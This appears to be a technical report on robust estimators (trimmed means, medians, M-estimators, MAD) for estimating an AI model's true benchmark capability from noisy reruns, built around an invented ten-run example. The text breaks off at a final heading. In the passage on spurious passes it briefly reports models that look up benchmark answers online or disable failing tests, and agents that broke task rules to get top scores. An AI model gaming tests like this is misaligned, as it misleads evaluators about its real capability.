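# Robust estimates of a model's capability from noisy evaluation runs, and how many reruns they need

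## What an evaluation run measures and how it can go wrong

Evaluators measure what an AI model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an automatic check on each answer. When they repeat the measurement, the score changes, partly because the model's answers vary between runs and partly because of faults unrelated to the model, such as a server crash, a dropped connection, or a checking script that rejects a correct answer. Robust statistics deals with data in which most values are sound but a minority are not. Its estimators (rules that turn a set of measurements into a single figure) limit how much a few bad values can shift the result. How much they help with benchmark scores depends on what a score consists of and how it goes wrong.

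### Tasks, attempts and runs

A task is one problem in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 tasks. In each, the model receives a software repository and a report of a fault in it, and automated tests check whether the model's repair works. An attempt is one try at one task, and it usually scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. The run score is the percentage of tasks passed, so a model that passes 300 of 500 tasks scores 60%. A rerun is another run of the same model under the same settings.

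The literature has no settled terms for tasks and attempts. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls an attempt a "trial". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls a task an "instance" and an attempt a "sample". Official guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) calls tasks "test items" and attempts "trials".

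Milletarì and Kundu assume that a given model, in a given setup, has a fixed probability of passing each task, which we can only estimate from repeated attempts. This report uses "true capability" to mean the average of these probabilities over all the tasks in the benchmark, which a run's score estimates. With N tasks and passing probabilities p₁ to p_N, true capability equals (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N. For example, if a model passes three tasks with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its true capability on that benchmark is 60%, yet no single run can score 60%, because the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. With 500 tasks, the possible scores are much closer together and lucky passes largely offset unlucky fails, but scores still vary by chance from run to run.

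A model's true capability is defined only for a particular setup. A model that works as an agent, calling tools and running commands, does so inside a harness, the software that gives it its tools, runs the tasks and records the results. The research group Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Time and memory limits matter too. In experiments by Buchanan and colleagues, a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running the same model. A claim such as "this model's true capability is 60%" is therefore complete only if it states the harness, the time limit and the memory limit, and it assumes that nothing outside the model interferes.

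The same condition determines what counts as a failure of the model. An agent that uses up its stated hour without solving the task has failed. If the machine shuts the agent down after twenty minutes, or gives it half the stated memory, the resulting 0 is an external failure, meaning that its cause lies outside the model. Buchanan and colleagues make this distinction when they sort attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They keep passes, completed wrong answers and attempts that hit the agent's time limit, and they exclude crashes and service interruptions.

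True capability in this sense covers only the benchmark's own tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough independent reruns can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as one likes, but do not reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

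### Reruns, retraining and seeds

Much of the advice on averaging repeated runs comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. In that field, a "run" usually means training a new model from scratch, changing only the seed (the number that starts a random generator), and researchers report results over several "seeds". The spread in those results shows how much the outcome of the training recipe varies, rather than how much one model's score varies when it is evaluated again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment with ten training runs that differed only in their seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five and averaged, the two learning curves were far enough apart to pass for different algorithms.

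A rerun repeats the test on the same trained model. The spread between trainings can be much larger than the spread between reruns, as *The FID Lottery* (2026) shows for image generators. Its experiment covers 25 trainings of one recipe and ten sets of sample images from each trained model, all scored on a standard measure of image quality. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from a fixed model did. Ten times as many samples per model would shrink the spread between sample sets by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) but would not change the spread between trainings. Estimating how good a training method is therefore requires new trainings. For the capability of one finished model, reruns are the right kind of repetition, and the spread between trainings is irrelevant.

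Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation between runs. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how freely it picks among the likely ones. At zero it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input gives the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause of the remaining variation to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different sums, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. Thinking Machines asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and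 got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City".

In that test, calculation routines that do not depend on batch size made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly. Most evaluators of commercial models do not control the server, however, and an agent's results depend on more than the model's arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that a seed cannot keep a webpage unchanged, prevent a timeout or control how a hosting service handles a request. In the experiments reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), the seed number has no effect because it is a label that no part of the code reads.

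Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance being measured. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs each of several coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. One model's average score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature zero, and scores at temperature zero still varied by several points between runs. Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, ten identical runs would give no more information about the model's probability of passing each task than one run.

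### Four sources of a wrong score

A run's score can differ from the model's true capability because the model's behavior varies by chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do professional work in business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across runs, even though the software started from the same state each time. A different early choice by the agent changes the steps that follow. This variation is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and averaging over reruns reduces its effect.

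Some failures ruin a whole run. The infrastructure errors that Buchanan and colleagues list include interruptions at the company serving the model and authentication errors. If the access key expires a fifth of the way through a run, every later call fails, and a harness that records failed calls as failed attempts will score the rest of the run as 0s. The run score is then about a fifth of what it should be, and a reader can't identify the cause from the score alone.

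Other failures affect individual attempts scattered across a run. Epoch AI tested several openly available models on 198 science questions through various hosting companies. Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, and some returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI retried errors up to three times and scored those that remained as failures, to show how a host can affect a score. For the results it publishes on its benchmarking hub, it clears such errors first, except in pathological cases. Infrastructure errors can be common, and they accounted for roughly 27% of attempts in the Terminal-Bench data before filtering. If such errors cause 5% of attempts to fail at random, a model with a true capability of 60% will average 57%, without any run looking unusual.

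Systematic failures recur across reruns, or depend on the task or the model, so averaging does not cancel them. For example, the checker for polyglot-c-py, a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, rejected valid solutions. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired it, the pass rate across the agents they tested rose from 5% to 80%. More reruns with the old checker would only have made the estimate of the wrong pass rate more precise. The line between systematic and scattered failures is not sharp. Rate limits look random from one attempt to the next, but in Epoch AI's tests they occurred mainly on certain hosts, so a model that an evaluator can reach only through such a host will lose points in every rerun.

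Unlike the external failures described so far, spurious passes raise the score. On another Terminal-Bench task, overfull-hbox, a broken setup left the checker with no correct answer to compare against, and it accepted wrong outputs. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the setup was repaired. Models also find shortcuts, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators of models that look up benchmark answers online or disable the tests they are failing. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and in 10 of 312 runs the agent broke the task's rules on data use. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, which an evaluator suspicious only of low scores would have kept.

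### The contamination model

Robust statistics has a standard description of data that are mostly sound, the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber. In the general form that Loh gives in lecture notes on the subject, with the letters slightly changed, each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)F + εG.

In the formula, F is the process we want to measure and G is any other process. Each observation is drawn independently, from F with probability 1 − ε and from G with probability ε, which is called the contamination share. The observer sees the value but not which process produced it.

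The model's strength is that evaluators can use it without knowing G. Ruined runs can score anything from 0 to 100, and evaluators don't need to work out in advance how an outage affects a score. The model does assume that each coin toss is independent of the other tosses and of the value F would have produced. As observations accumulate, the plain mean converges to (1 − ε) times the mean of F plus ε times the mean of G, so additional reruns bring it closer to the wrong value.

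Chance variation in the evaluated model's behavior is the spread of F, not contamination. The contamination model best fits failures that ruin whole runs. The observations are then run scores, ε is the share of ruined runs, and the assumption holds as long as outages occur independently of what the evaluated model is doing. It holds less well if the evaluator launches all the runs in the same hour, because one outage can then affect several of them.

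Scattered failures fit the contamination model only when the observations are single attempts. If 5% of attempts fail at random, the chance that a run of 500 attempts has no failures is less than one in a hundred billion. Practically every run score is therefore slightly too low, and there is no majority of sound scores for a robust estimate to rely on. Using single attempts is also difficult, because F and G both produce 0s, and a 0 from a dropped connection looks exactly like a 0 from a wrong answer.

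Systematic failures do not fit the coin-flip model. A faulty checker affects every rerun, so no run of that task is clean. In effect, F itself has shifted, and the scores give no way to recover the original F.

In an invented example of the favourable case, a model has a true capability of 60% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and an evaluator runs it ten times. Eight runs finish undisturbed and score 58.4, 59.2, 59.6, 60.0, 60.4, 60.8, 61.4 and 62.2. Outages disrupt the other two, which score 41.8 and 12.6. The score of 12.6 corresponds to 63 passes, the average this model would get if the service went down after 105 attempts and the harness recorded the remaining 395 as fails. The score of 41.8 corresponds to losing about 150 attempts to an outage. Here F is the process that scatters scores around 60, G is the effect of the outages, and the contamination share is 20%. The plain mean of the ten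 scores is 53.6, which is 6.4 points below the true capability and 4.8 points below the lowest undisturbed score.

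## Estimating the centre: trimmed means, medians and M-estimators

The eight undisturbed runs in the invented example average 60.25, and an evaluator who knew which eight they were would report that figure. A robust estimator has to get close to it using all ten scores, without information about which runs were disturbed. Each run score adds up hundreds of passes and fails, so undisturbed scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Because the distribution is symmetric, its mean, median and trimmed means are all equal. With enough undisturbed runs, the usual estimators of the centre would therefore agree, but they differ in how they treat disturbed runs.

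### Influence, breakdown and efficiency

Suppose the evaluator has only the eight sound runs, with a mean of 60.25 and a median of 60.2, and adds a ninth that crashes. If the ninth run scores 12.6, the mean falls to 55.0 and the median to 60.0. If it scores 0, the mean falls to 53.6 and the median is still 60.0.

Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, turns this comparison into a curve. Take n − 1 fixed observations, add one more at x, and multiply the resulting change in the estimate T by n:

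SC(x) = n × [T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

For the mean, this sensitivity curve is a straight line, x minus the mean of the other observations, and is unbounded in both directions. For the median, the curve is flat once x lies above or below the middle values, so moving x further out does not change the estimate.

The curve depends on the particular sample. Its large-sample version, the influence function, depends only on the estimator and on the distribution F of sound values. It comes from mixing a tiny share ε of a fixed value x into F and measuring how fast the estimate moves:

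IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here Δₓ is the distribution that always yields x, so this is the contamination model again, with G set to Δₓ and ε shrinking to zero. One observation at x moves an estimate based on n observations by roughly IF(x)/n, so a robust estimator needs a bounded influence function. For the mean, IF(x) is x minus the mean of F, which is unbounded.

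The influence function describes the effect of one bad value, or a very small share of them, while the breakdown point covers larger shares. The breakdown point is the largest share of the observations that someone could replace with arbitrary numbers without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is zero, since one bad value can move the mean any distance. Benchmark scores can't leave the range from 0 to 100, so for them breakdown means that the bad runs determine where in that range the estimate ends up. Authors count bad values in two ways. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, count how many an estimator tolerates, which is four out of ten for the median. Rousseeuw counts the smallest number that breaks it, which is five. The figures below use the first convention.

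When every run is sound and the data are normal, robust estimators are less precise than the mean, which has the smallest variance that any reasonable estimator can reach in large samples. An estimator's efficiency is the mean's variance divided by its own. The median has an efficiency of about 64%, so it needs about 16 sound runs to match the precision of a mean of ten. This figure can also be calculated from the influence function, because in large samples n times the estimator's variance equals the average of IF(x)² over F.

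### Trimmed means, winsorized means and the median

To compute a trimmed mean, sort the scores from lowest to highest, discard the k lowest and the k highest, and average the rest. With x₍₁₎ for the lowest score and x₍ₙ₎ for the highest, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, write it as

(x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k)

With k = 0 this is the plain mean, 53.6 in the example. A 10% trimmed mean of ten runs has k = 1. It discards 12.6 and 62.2 and comes to 57.7, still 2.3 points below the true capability, because it drops only one of the two bad runs. The other bad run, 41.8, has an eighth of the weight, while the other seven retained scores average 60.0. If the second outage had also produced a score of 12.6, the 10% trimmed mean would be about 54. The 20% trimmed mean, with k = 2, drops both bad runs along with 61.4 and 62.2, and the remaining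 six average 59.7.

In general, a trimmed mean that drops a share α of the scores at each end has a breakdown point of α. Hampel (1973) notes in *Robust Estimation* that the estimate can break down when outliers exceed that share on just one side. Outages push scores down, so trimming the highest scores gives no protection against them.

One might expect a discarded run to have no influence at all, but it has some. For a normal F with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let q be the value that a share α of F exceeds. The influence function of the trimmed mean is then

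- x / (1 − 2α) when x lies between −q and q
- −q / (1 − 2α) below that range and +q / (1 − 2α) above it

The trimmed mean's influence function rises in the middle and is flat at the ends, where its magnitude stays above zero because a bad run takes up one of the places to be trimmed. In the example, the two outages take both places at the low end, so trimming removes the two highest sound runs and none of the lowest, which gives 59.7 instead of 60.25. The shortfall would be the same if the outages had left scores of 0 and 50.

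On clean normal data the efficiency is about 94% for the 10% trimmed mean, 87% for the 20% version and 84% for the 25% version. (Rousseeuw's slides give 95% for the 25% trimmed mean. This is a slip, since the variance formula in the same slides yields 84%.)

The winsorized mean keeps n values but pulls in the extremes. It replaces each of the k lowest scores with x₍ₖ₊₁₎ and each of the k highest with x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎, and then averages:

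[k·x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + (x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) + k·x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎] / n

For the ten scores, the Winsorised mean is 59.7 with k = 2 and 56.5 with k = 1. The k = 1 estimate is worse than the matching trimmed mean because it replaces 12.6 with a second copy of 41.8. The breakdown point is again α. The influence function at a normal F equals x between −q and q, then jumps at the cut-off to a constant, q + α/f(q), where f is the density of F. It jumps because the value at the cut-off counts k + 1 times, which magnifies the effect of any shift in that value. Efficiency on normal data is slightly higher than for trimming, about 97% at 10% and 91% at 20%. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, study a related estimator that sets the cut-offs from one half of the data, then clips and averages the other half. Few evaluators have enough runs to split them this way.

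Winsorizing is named after Charles Winsor, a colleague of the statistician John Tukey. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, quotes Tukey's account of Winsor's principle that the size of a wild observation is untrustworthy, but "the direction of its deviation (e.g. high or low) is worthy of attention". This makes sense for an instrument that occasionally exaggerates a real deviation, but less sense for a crashed run, which is low because a server went down, regardless of what the model could do.

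The median is the mean after the most trimming possible. It is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when n is even, which here is (59.6 + 60.0)/2 = 59.8. For a normal F with standard deviation 1, its influence function is −1.25 for every x below the centre and +1.25 for every x above it, and no estimator of the centre has a smaller maximum influence on normal data. Four bad runs out of ten cannot move the median outside the range of the sound scores, and in large samples its breakdown point approaches 50%. No estimator that shifts and stretches with the data can have a higher breakdown point, because once most values are bad, we cannot tell from the scores alone which ones are bad. The median's drawback is low efficiency (64%), because apart from the middle one or two scores, it uses only whether each score is high or low.

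### M-estimators

The mean is the number T that minimizes the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − T)². The median minimizes the sum of the absolute distances |xᵢ − T|. Huber proposed in 1964 to allow other functions ρ of the distance and to choose T so that the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) is as small as possible. Estimators of this kind are M-estimators. When ρ has a derivative ψ, the minimum is where the pulls of the observations cancel:

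ψ(x₁ − T) + ψ(x₂ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

The mean uses ψ(x) = x, so each observation pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it, while the median uses ψ(x) = −1 or +1, so every observation pulls equally hard. Huber's ψ combines the two, with a pull that is proportional to distance up to a threshold b and constant beyond it. The influence function of an M-estimator is ψ(x) divided by the average slope of ψ over F, so one can tell from ψ how an outlier will affect the estimate, or design ψ to produce the effect one wants.

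Because b has no meaning until one knows how widely sound scores scatter, software first divides the distances by a robust estimate of spread. For the ten scores such an estimate is 1.78 points. With the usual b = 1.345, the threshold is 1.345 × 1.78 = 2.39 points. The two disrupted runs lie far beyond it, and each pulls down with a force of 2.39. The score of 62.2 lies slightly beyond it on the other side and pulls up with 2.39. The other seven scores, which sum to 419.8, pull in full. The balance is

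(419.8 − 7T) − 2.39 − 2.39 + 2.39 = 0

and T = 59.6. A run that scored 12.6 has had the effect of one that scored about 57.

Huber's estimator with b = 1.345 has 95% efficiency on normal data and, with a suitable estimate of spread, a 50% breakdown point. The 25% trimmed mean's influence function has the same general shape, rising and then flat, but it breaks down at 25% because it removes a fixed number of scores, whereas Huber's estimator limits the influence of every score beyond the threshold, however many there are. Raising b moves Huber's estimator towards the mean, and lowering it moves the estimator towards the median. Changing b doesn't affect the breakdown point, but a larger b allows a given share of bad runs to cause a larger error.

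Hampel calls Huber's 1964 work the "first theoretical breakthrough" in the field because it solved the problem for a whole class of contaminations at once. Huber fixed the contamination share ε, let the contamination G be any symmetric distribution, and looked for the worst case. The worst case is a distribution that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails, and the best estimator for it is Huber's, with b depending on ε. This estimator has a smaller variance under every other contamination in the class. Benchmark outages violate the symmetry assumption because crashed runs only score low. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, study the asymmetric case. The estimator is then also biased, so they look for M-estimators that keep a combination of bias and variance small.

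Some M-estimators go further and give distant values no influence. Tukey's bisquare uses ψ(x) = x(1 − x²/c²)² up to a distance c and zero beyond it. With c = 4.68 it also has 95% efficiency. In the example, c corresponds to 8.3 points, so both disrupted runs drop out while all eight sound runs count almost in full. The estimate is 60.2, the closest of any estimator to the sound mean of 60.25. However, the balance equation can have more than one solution. If several crashed runs scored near 42, there could be a second solution there, so the calculation should start from the median.

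### Averages of pairs and medians of blocks

The Hodges-Lehmann estimator takes the average of every pair of observations and then the median of those averages:

median of (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 over all pairs i < j

Ten runs form 45 pairs. In the example, 17 of these pairs include at least one disrupted run, and all 17 have averages below 53. The median of the 45 averages is the 23rd lowest, which is 59.6. It is the sixth lowest among the 28 pairs without a disrupted run.

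The same count gives the breakdown point. If a share ε of the runs is bad, a share (1 − ε)² of the pairs is clean in large samples, so clean pairs are the majority when ε is below 1 − 1/√2, or 29.3%. With ten runs, Park and colleagues' formulas allow two bad runs, or three if one also pairs each run with itself. The influence function at a normal F with standard deviation 1 is 2√π·(Φ(x) − ½), where Φ(x) is the share of F below x. It rises smoothly and levels off at 1.77. Efficiency on normal data is about 95%, which is high for an estimator that needs no threshold and no estimate of spread.

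The median of means is found by shuffling the observations into blocks of equal size, averaging each block and taking the median of those averages. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) states that there must be more than twice as many blocks as bad values, since each bad value can spoil at most one block. Two bad runs therefore require at least five blocks, which here are pairs. The result depends on the shuffle, and different pairings of the ten scores give anything from 58.8 to 60.6. On normal data with many blocks, the estimator's efficiency is 64%, the same as the median's, so averaging within blocks brings no improvement. The influence of a far-off value is limited but grows with block size, because a single bad run distorts the average of all the good runs in its block.

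With so few runs, there is little reason to prefer the median of means to the plain median, but it helps explain why the median of run scores works. Each run score is already an average over 500 attempts, so the median of ten run scores resembles a median of means with the runs as blocks. These blocks suit outages well because each outage's failures fall in only one or two of them. In the example, about 545 attempts failed for external reasons. If all 5,000 attempts were shuffled before being divided into blocks, it would take more than 1,090 blocks, of at most four attempts each, to guarantee that most blocks contained no such failures.

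On the ten scores, every estimator that withstands two bad runs gives a value within one point of 60.25, except the median of means when the shuffle is unlucky.

| Estimator | Estimate for the ten scores | Bad runs withstood out of ten | Breakdown point, large samples | Largest influence, in standard deviations | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53.6 | 0 | 0% | no limit | 100% |
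| 10% trimmed mean | 57.7 | 1 | 10% | 1.60 | 94% |
| 20% trimmed mean | 59.7 | 2 | 20% | 1.40 | 87% |
| 20% winsorized mean | 59.7 | 2 | 20% | 1.56 | 91% |
| Median | 59.8 | 4 | 50% | 1.25 | 64% |
| Huber, b = 1.345 | 59.6 | 4 | 50% | 1.64 | 95% |
| Bisquare, c = 4.68 | 60.2 | 4 | 50% | 1.77 | 95% |
| Hodges-Lehmann | 59.6 | 2 | 29% | 1.77 | 95% |
| Median of means, pairs | 58.8 to 60.6 | 2 | 25% | 1.77 | 64% |

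Most of the robust estimates fall about half a point short of 60.25, compared with 6.6 points for the mean. Both bad runs are low, so any rule that treats high and low scores alike gives an estimate slightly below the centre of the sound runs.

### Three to eight runs

Few evaluators run a large benchmark ten times. With fewer runs, the choice of estimator matters more, and the percentages in the estimators' names become misleading.

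Most of the trouble with trimmed means comes from rounding. The number of scores to drop at each end is αn, where α is the trimming fraction and n is the number of runs, and this is rarely a whole number. If the software rounds down, a 25% trimmed mean of three runs drops nothing, because αn is only 0.75. For scores of 59.6, 60.4 and 12.6, it returns the plain mean, 44.2, while the median is 59.6. Under this rule, a 25% trimmed mean starts to trim at four runs and a 10% trimmed mean at ten. Rousseeuw's slides use (n − 1)α, rounded down, instead of nα. With ten runs, a 10% trimmed mean then drops nothing and a 20% trimmed mean drops one run at each end, so the example's "20% trimmed mean" would be 57.7 instead of 59.7. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by reporting k, the number of runs dropped at each end.

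Rousseeuw and Verboven (2002), in *Robust estimation in very small samples*, studied samples of three to eight measurements, which are typical of laboratory work. They found that a robust estimate of the centre needs at least three values, and a robust estimate of the spread at least four. Some estimators with good large-sample properties lose them in samples this small. The Hodges-Lehmann estimator, for instance, equals the plain average when n = 4, so the 29% breakdown point in the table does not apply to four runs. Four ordered scores form six pairs, and the two middle pair averages are always those of the outermost pair and the innermost pair. The estimate is halfway between these two averages, which is the mean of all four scores. For scores of 12.6, 59.6, 60.4 and 61.4, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate is 48.5, while the median is 60.0.

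M-estimators also need care because they depend on an estimate of spread. Huber's "Proposal 2" solves for the centre and the spread together, but Rousseeuw and Verboven report that its lack of robustness is noticeable even in very small samples. Alternatively, one can compute a robust spread first and hold it fixed. The software package described in Adler's (2026) manual, *Robust Estimation in Very Small Samples*, implements Rousseeuw and Verboven's methods and takes this approach. It uses the function ψ(x) = (eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and +1, much as Huber's function does at its thresholds. For three or fewer values, the package returns the median.

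The median is therefore the sensible robust choice for three runs. Its efficiency relative to the mean is 74% for three normal observations, compared with 64% in large samples. The median still fails if two of the three runs are bad, which can easily happen if the evaluator starts all three during the same outage and two of them crash.

### Tests on simulated and historical data

The case for these estimators began in 1960, when Tukey examined mixtures of two normal distributions with the same centre, the second three times as wide as the first. Such mild contamination is hard to notice in a plot. Hampel reports that when the wider distribution supplies 10% of the values, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%, below that of the median. The efficiency of a 6% trimmed mean stays above roughly 95% whenever the wider distribution supplies between 0 and 10% of the values. According to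 Kafadar, Tukey concluded that a trimmed mean is a "frequently useful compromise". In a 1962 article, Tukey proposed trimmed and winsorized means for data with outliers. Oliveira and colleagues say he also suggested letting the data determine how much to trim.

Tukey, Huber, Hampel and others compared about 70 estimators on some 20 distributions, mostly with samples of 20, in a seminar at Princeton in 1970–71. Trimmed means, Huber's estimators and the Hodges-Lehmann estimator did well. But when very distant outliers could occur, they were less efficient than M-estimators that reduce the influence of such values to zero. Crashed runs are often very distant outliers, so this result favours estimators like the bisquare for benchmark scores, provided there are enough runs to estimate the spread.

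Hampel also analyses ten measured differences in how much two drugs prolonged sleep, a dataset that textbooks had long used to illustrate normally distributed measurements. Nine of the values lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, and the robust estimates range from 1.24 to 1.40. The 95% confidence interval around the 20% trimmed mean is about half as long as the interval around the plain mean. The robust estimates agree with one another, but the example can't show that they are correct because nobody knows the true difference between the drugs.

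*Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (Stigler, 1977) applied eleven estimators to old measurements of physical constants and compared the results with the far more accurate values known today. The twenty data sets came from measurements of the sun's parallax (which gives its distance) from 1761, the earth's mean density from 1798, and the speed of light from around 1880. Light trimming improved somewhat on the plain mean, but the plain mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators. Oliveira and colleagues report that the 10% trimmed mean was often among the best. They add that a 1982 analysis by Rocke and colleagues "does not quite corroborate" this ranking, although the trimmed mean still performed well in it.

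These results are not a recommendation to trim 10% of evaluation runs. In the example, the sound scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and one crashed run is almost 48 points off. Outliers that extreme increase the error of the mean, and of estimates with too little trimming, much more than slightly heavy tails do. The twenty data sets are also less varied than they might appear. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* explains that Stigler divided one series of 100 measurements into five sets of 20 for convenience, and that the physicist Albert Michelson had not run the experiments in those sets. Several conditions changed during the series, so treating the measurements as independent draws from one distribution is only an approximation.

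Michelson's series also shows that no choice of estimator can remove an error shared by all the measurements. Stigler considered this kind of error, called bias, when he compared the estimates with modern values. Bias shifts the mean, the median and every M-estimate by the same amount, just as a faulty checker lowers the score of every rerun of a benchmark. DASL's *Michelson*, a page in a teaching collection of data sets, lists the 100 values from 1879 and the accepted speed of light in a vacuum, 299,792.5 km/s. Michelson measured in air, where light is slightly slower, so Stigler compared these measurements with a lower value, 299,734.5 km/s. The mean of the 100 values is about 299,852 km/s and the median is 299,850 km/s, so the two estimates differ by about 2 km/s and both are more than 115 km/s above Stigler's value.

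## Estimating the spread and flagging bad runs

Huber's estimator and the bisquare both require an estimate of how widely sound scores scatter, and for the ten scores both used 1.78 points. An evaluator also needs this estimate to judge whether a low run is suspiciously low and to state the precision of the final result. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, fails for all three purposes when a few runs are bad.

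### Masking

The ten scores have a standard deviation of 15.6 points, while the eight sound ones have a standard deviation of 1.2. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here it would flag only scores below 6.9 or above 100.4, so even the run that scored 12.6 passes. This effect, in which bad runs inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule misses them, is called masking.

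The three-standard-deviation rule can't flag any run in a set of ten, whatever the scores, because no value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for n = 10. Nine runs at 60 and one at 0 reach that limit. A two-standard-deviation rule flags the 12.6, which is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. It misses the 41.8, which is only 0.8 below, unless someone removes the 12.6 and recalculates. If both outages had left scores of 12.6, each would be 1.9 standard deviations below the mean and the rule would flag neither.

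Park and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of factory quality control, which uses the same three-standard-deviation limits. They drew ten groups of five measurements with a true standard deviation of 1, so the limits should lie 3 units from the centre. Shifting one of the fifty measurements by 50 units moved the limits to almost 10 when they were based on standard deviations, and to 3.1 when they were based on the median absolute deviation, a robust estimate of spread.

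### Robust estimates of spread

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median:

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their median, multiplied by 1.4826. The factor puts the MAD on the same scale as the standard deviation, because half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The median of the ten scores is 59.8, and their distances from it, in order, are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 2.4, 18.0 and 47.2. The middle two average 1.2, so the MAD is 1.2 × 1.4826, or 1.78. The two disrupted runs lie 10 and 27 MADs below the median, and no other run is more than 1.4 MADs away.

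The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Dividing it by 1.349 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, according to lecture notes from the Czech Technical University in Prague. If we take the medians of the lower and upper halves as the quartiles, the range is 60.8 − 58.4 = 2.4 points and the estimate is again 1.78. But if a third run crashed, the lower quartile would be a crashed run's score, while the MAD can withstand four crashed runs.

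In 1993 Rousseeuw and Croux proposed two alternatives that compare runs with one another instead of with a centre. The first, as NIST's *SN SCALE* defines it, is

Sn = 1.1926 × medianᵢ { medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| }

For each run, one finds its typical distance from the runs, and then takes the median of those typical distances. For the ten scores this gives 1.8 or 1.9, depending on how the software takes the median of an even number of values. The second, Qn, puts all the distances between pairs in order and picks one about a quarter of the way up. With h equal to n/2, rounded down, plus 1, it is

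Qn = 2.2191 × the k-th smallest |xᵢ − xⱼ|, where k = h(h − 1)/2

For ten runs, there are 45 pairs, h is 6, and k is 15. The fifteenth smallest distance is 1.4 points, which gives an estimated spread of 3.1 points before correcting for the small number of runs and 2.2 points after.

| Estimator | Ten scores, uncorrected | Corrected for n = 10 | Breakdown point, large samples | Efficiency on normal data |
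|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 15.6 | 16.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Interquartile range / 1.349 | 1.8 | – | 25% | 37% |
| MAD | 1.8 | 1.9 | 50% | 37% |
| Sn | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% | 58% |
| Qn | 3.1 | 2.2 | 50% | 82% |

The breakdown points and efficiencies come from CRAN's *Introduction to robscale*, the guide to a software package. Efficiency here compares an estimator's variance with that of the standard deviation. All the robust estimates exceed the sound runs' spread of 1.2 points, because the two disrupted runs still count as distant and raise the median distance. An error of a point or less does not affect flagging when the bad runs are 18 and 47 points away.

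These efficiencies are for large samples. Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample Rousseeuw-Croux scale estimators*, reports that Sn and Qn are noticeably less efficient in small samples. The MAD is more efficient in small samples than in large ones, and Park and colleagues put its efficiency at 47% for ten runs. Even so, their variances imply that the corrected MAD of ten sound runs is typically off by more than a third of the true spread. The standard deviation is off by about a quarter, so any spread estimated from ten runs is only a rough guide for planning further runs.

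### Corrections for three to ten runs

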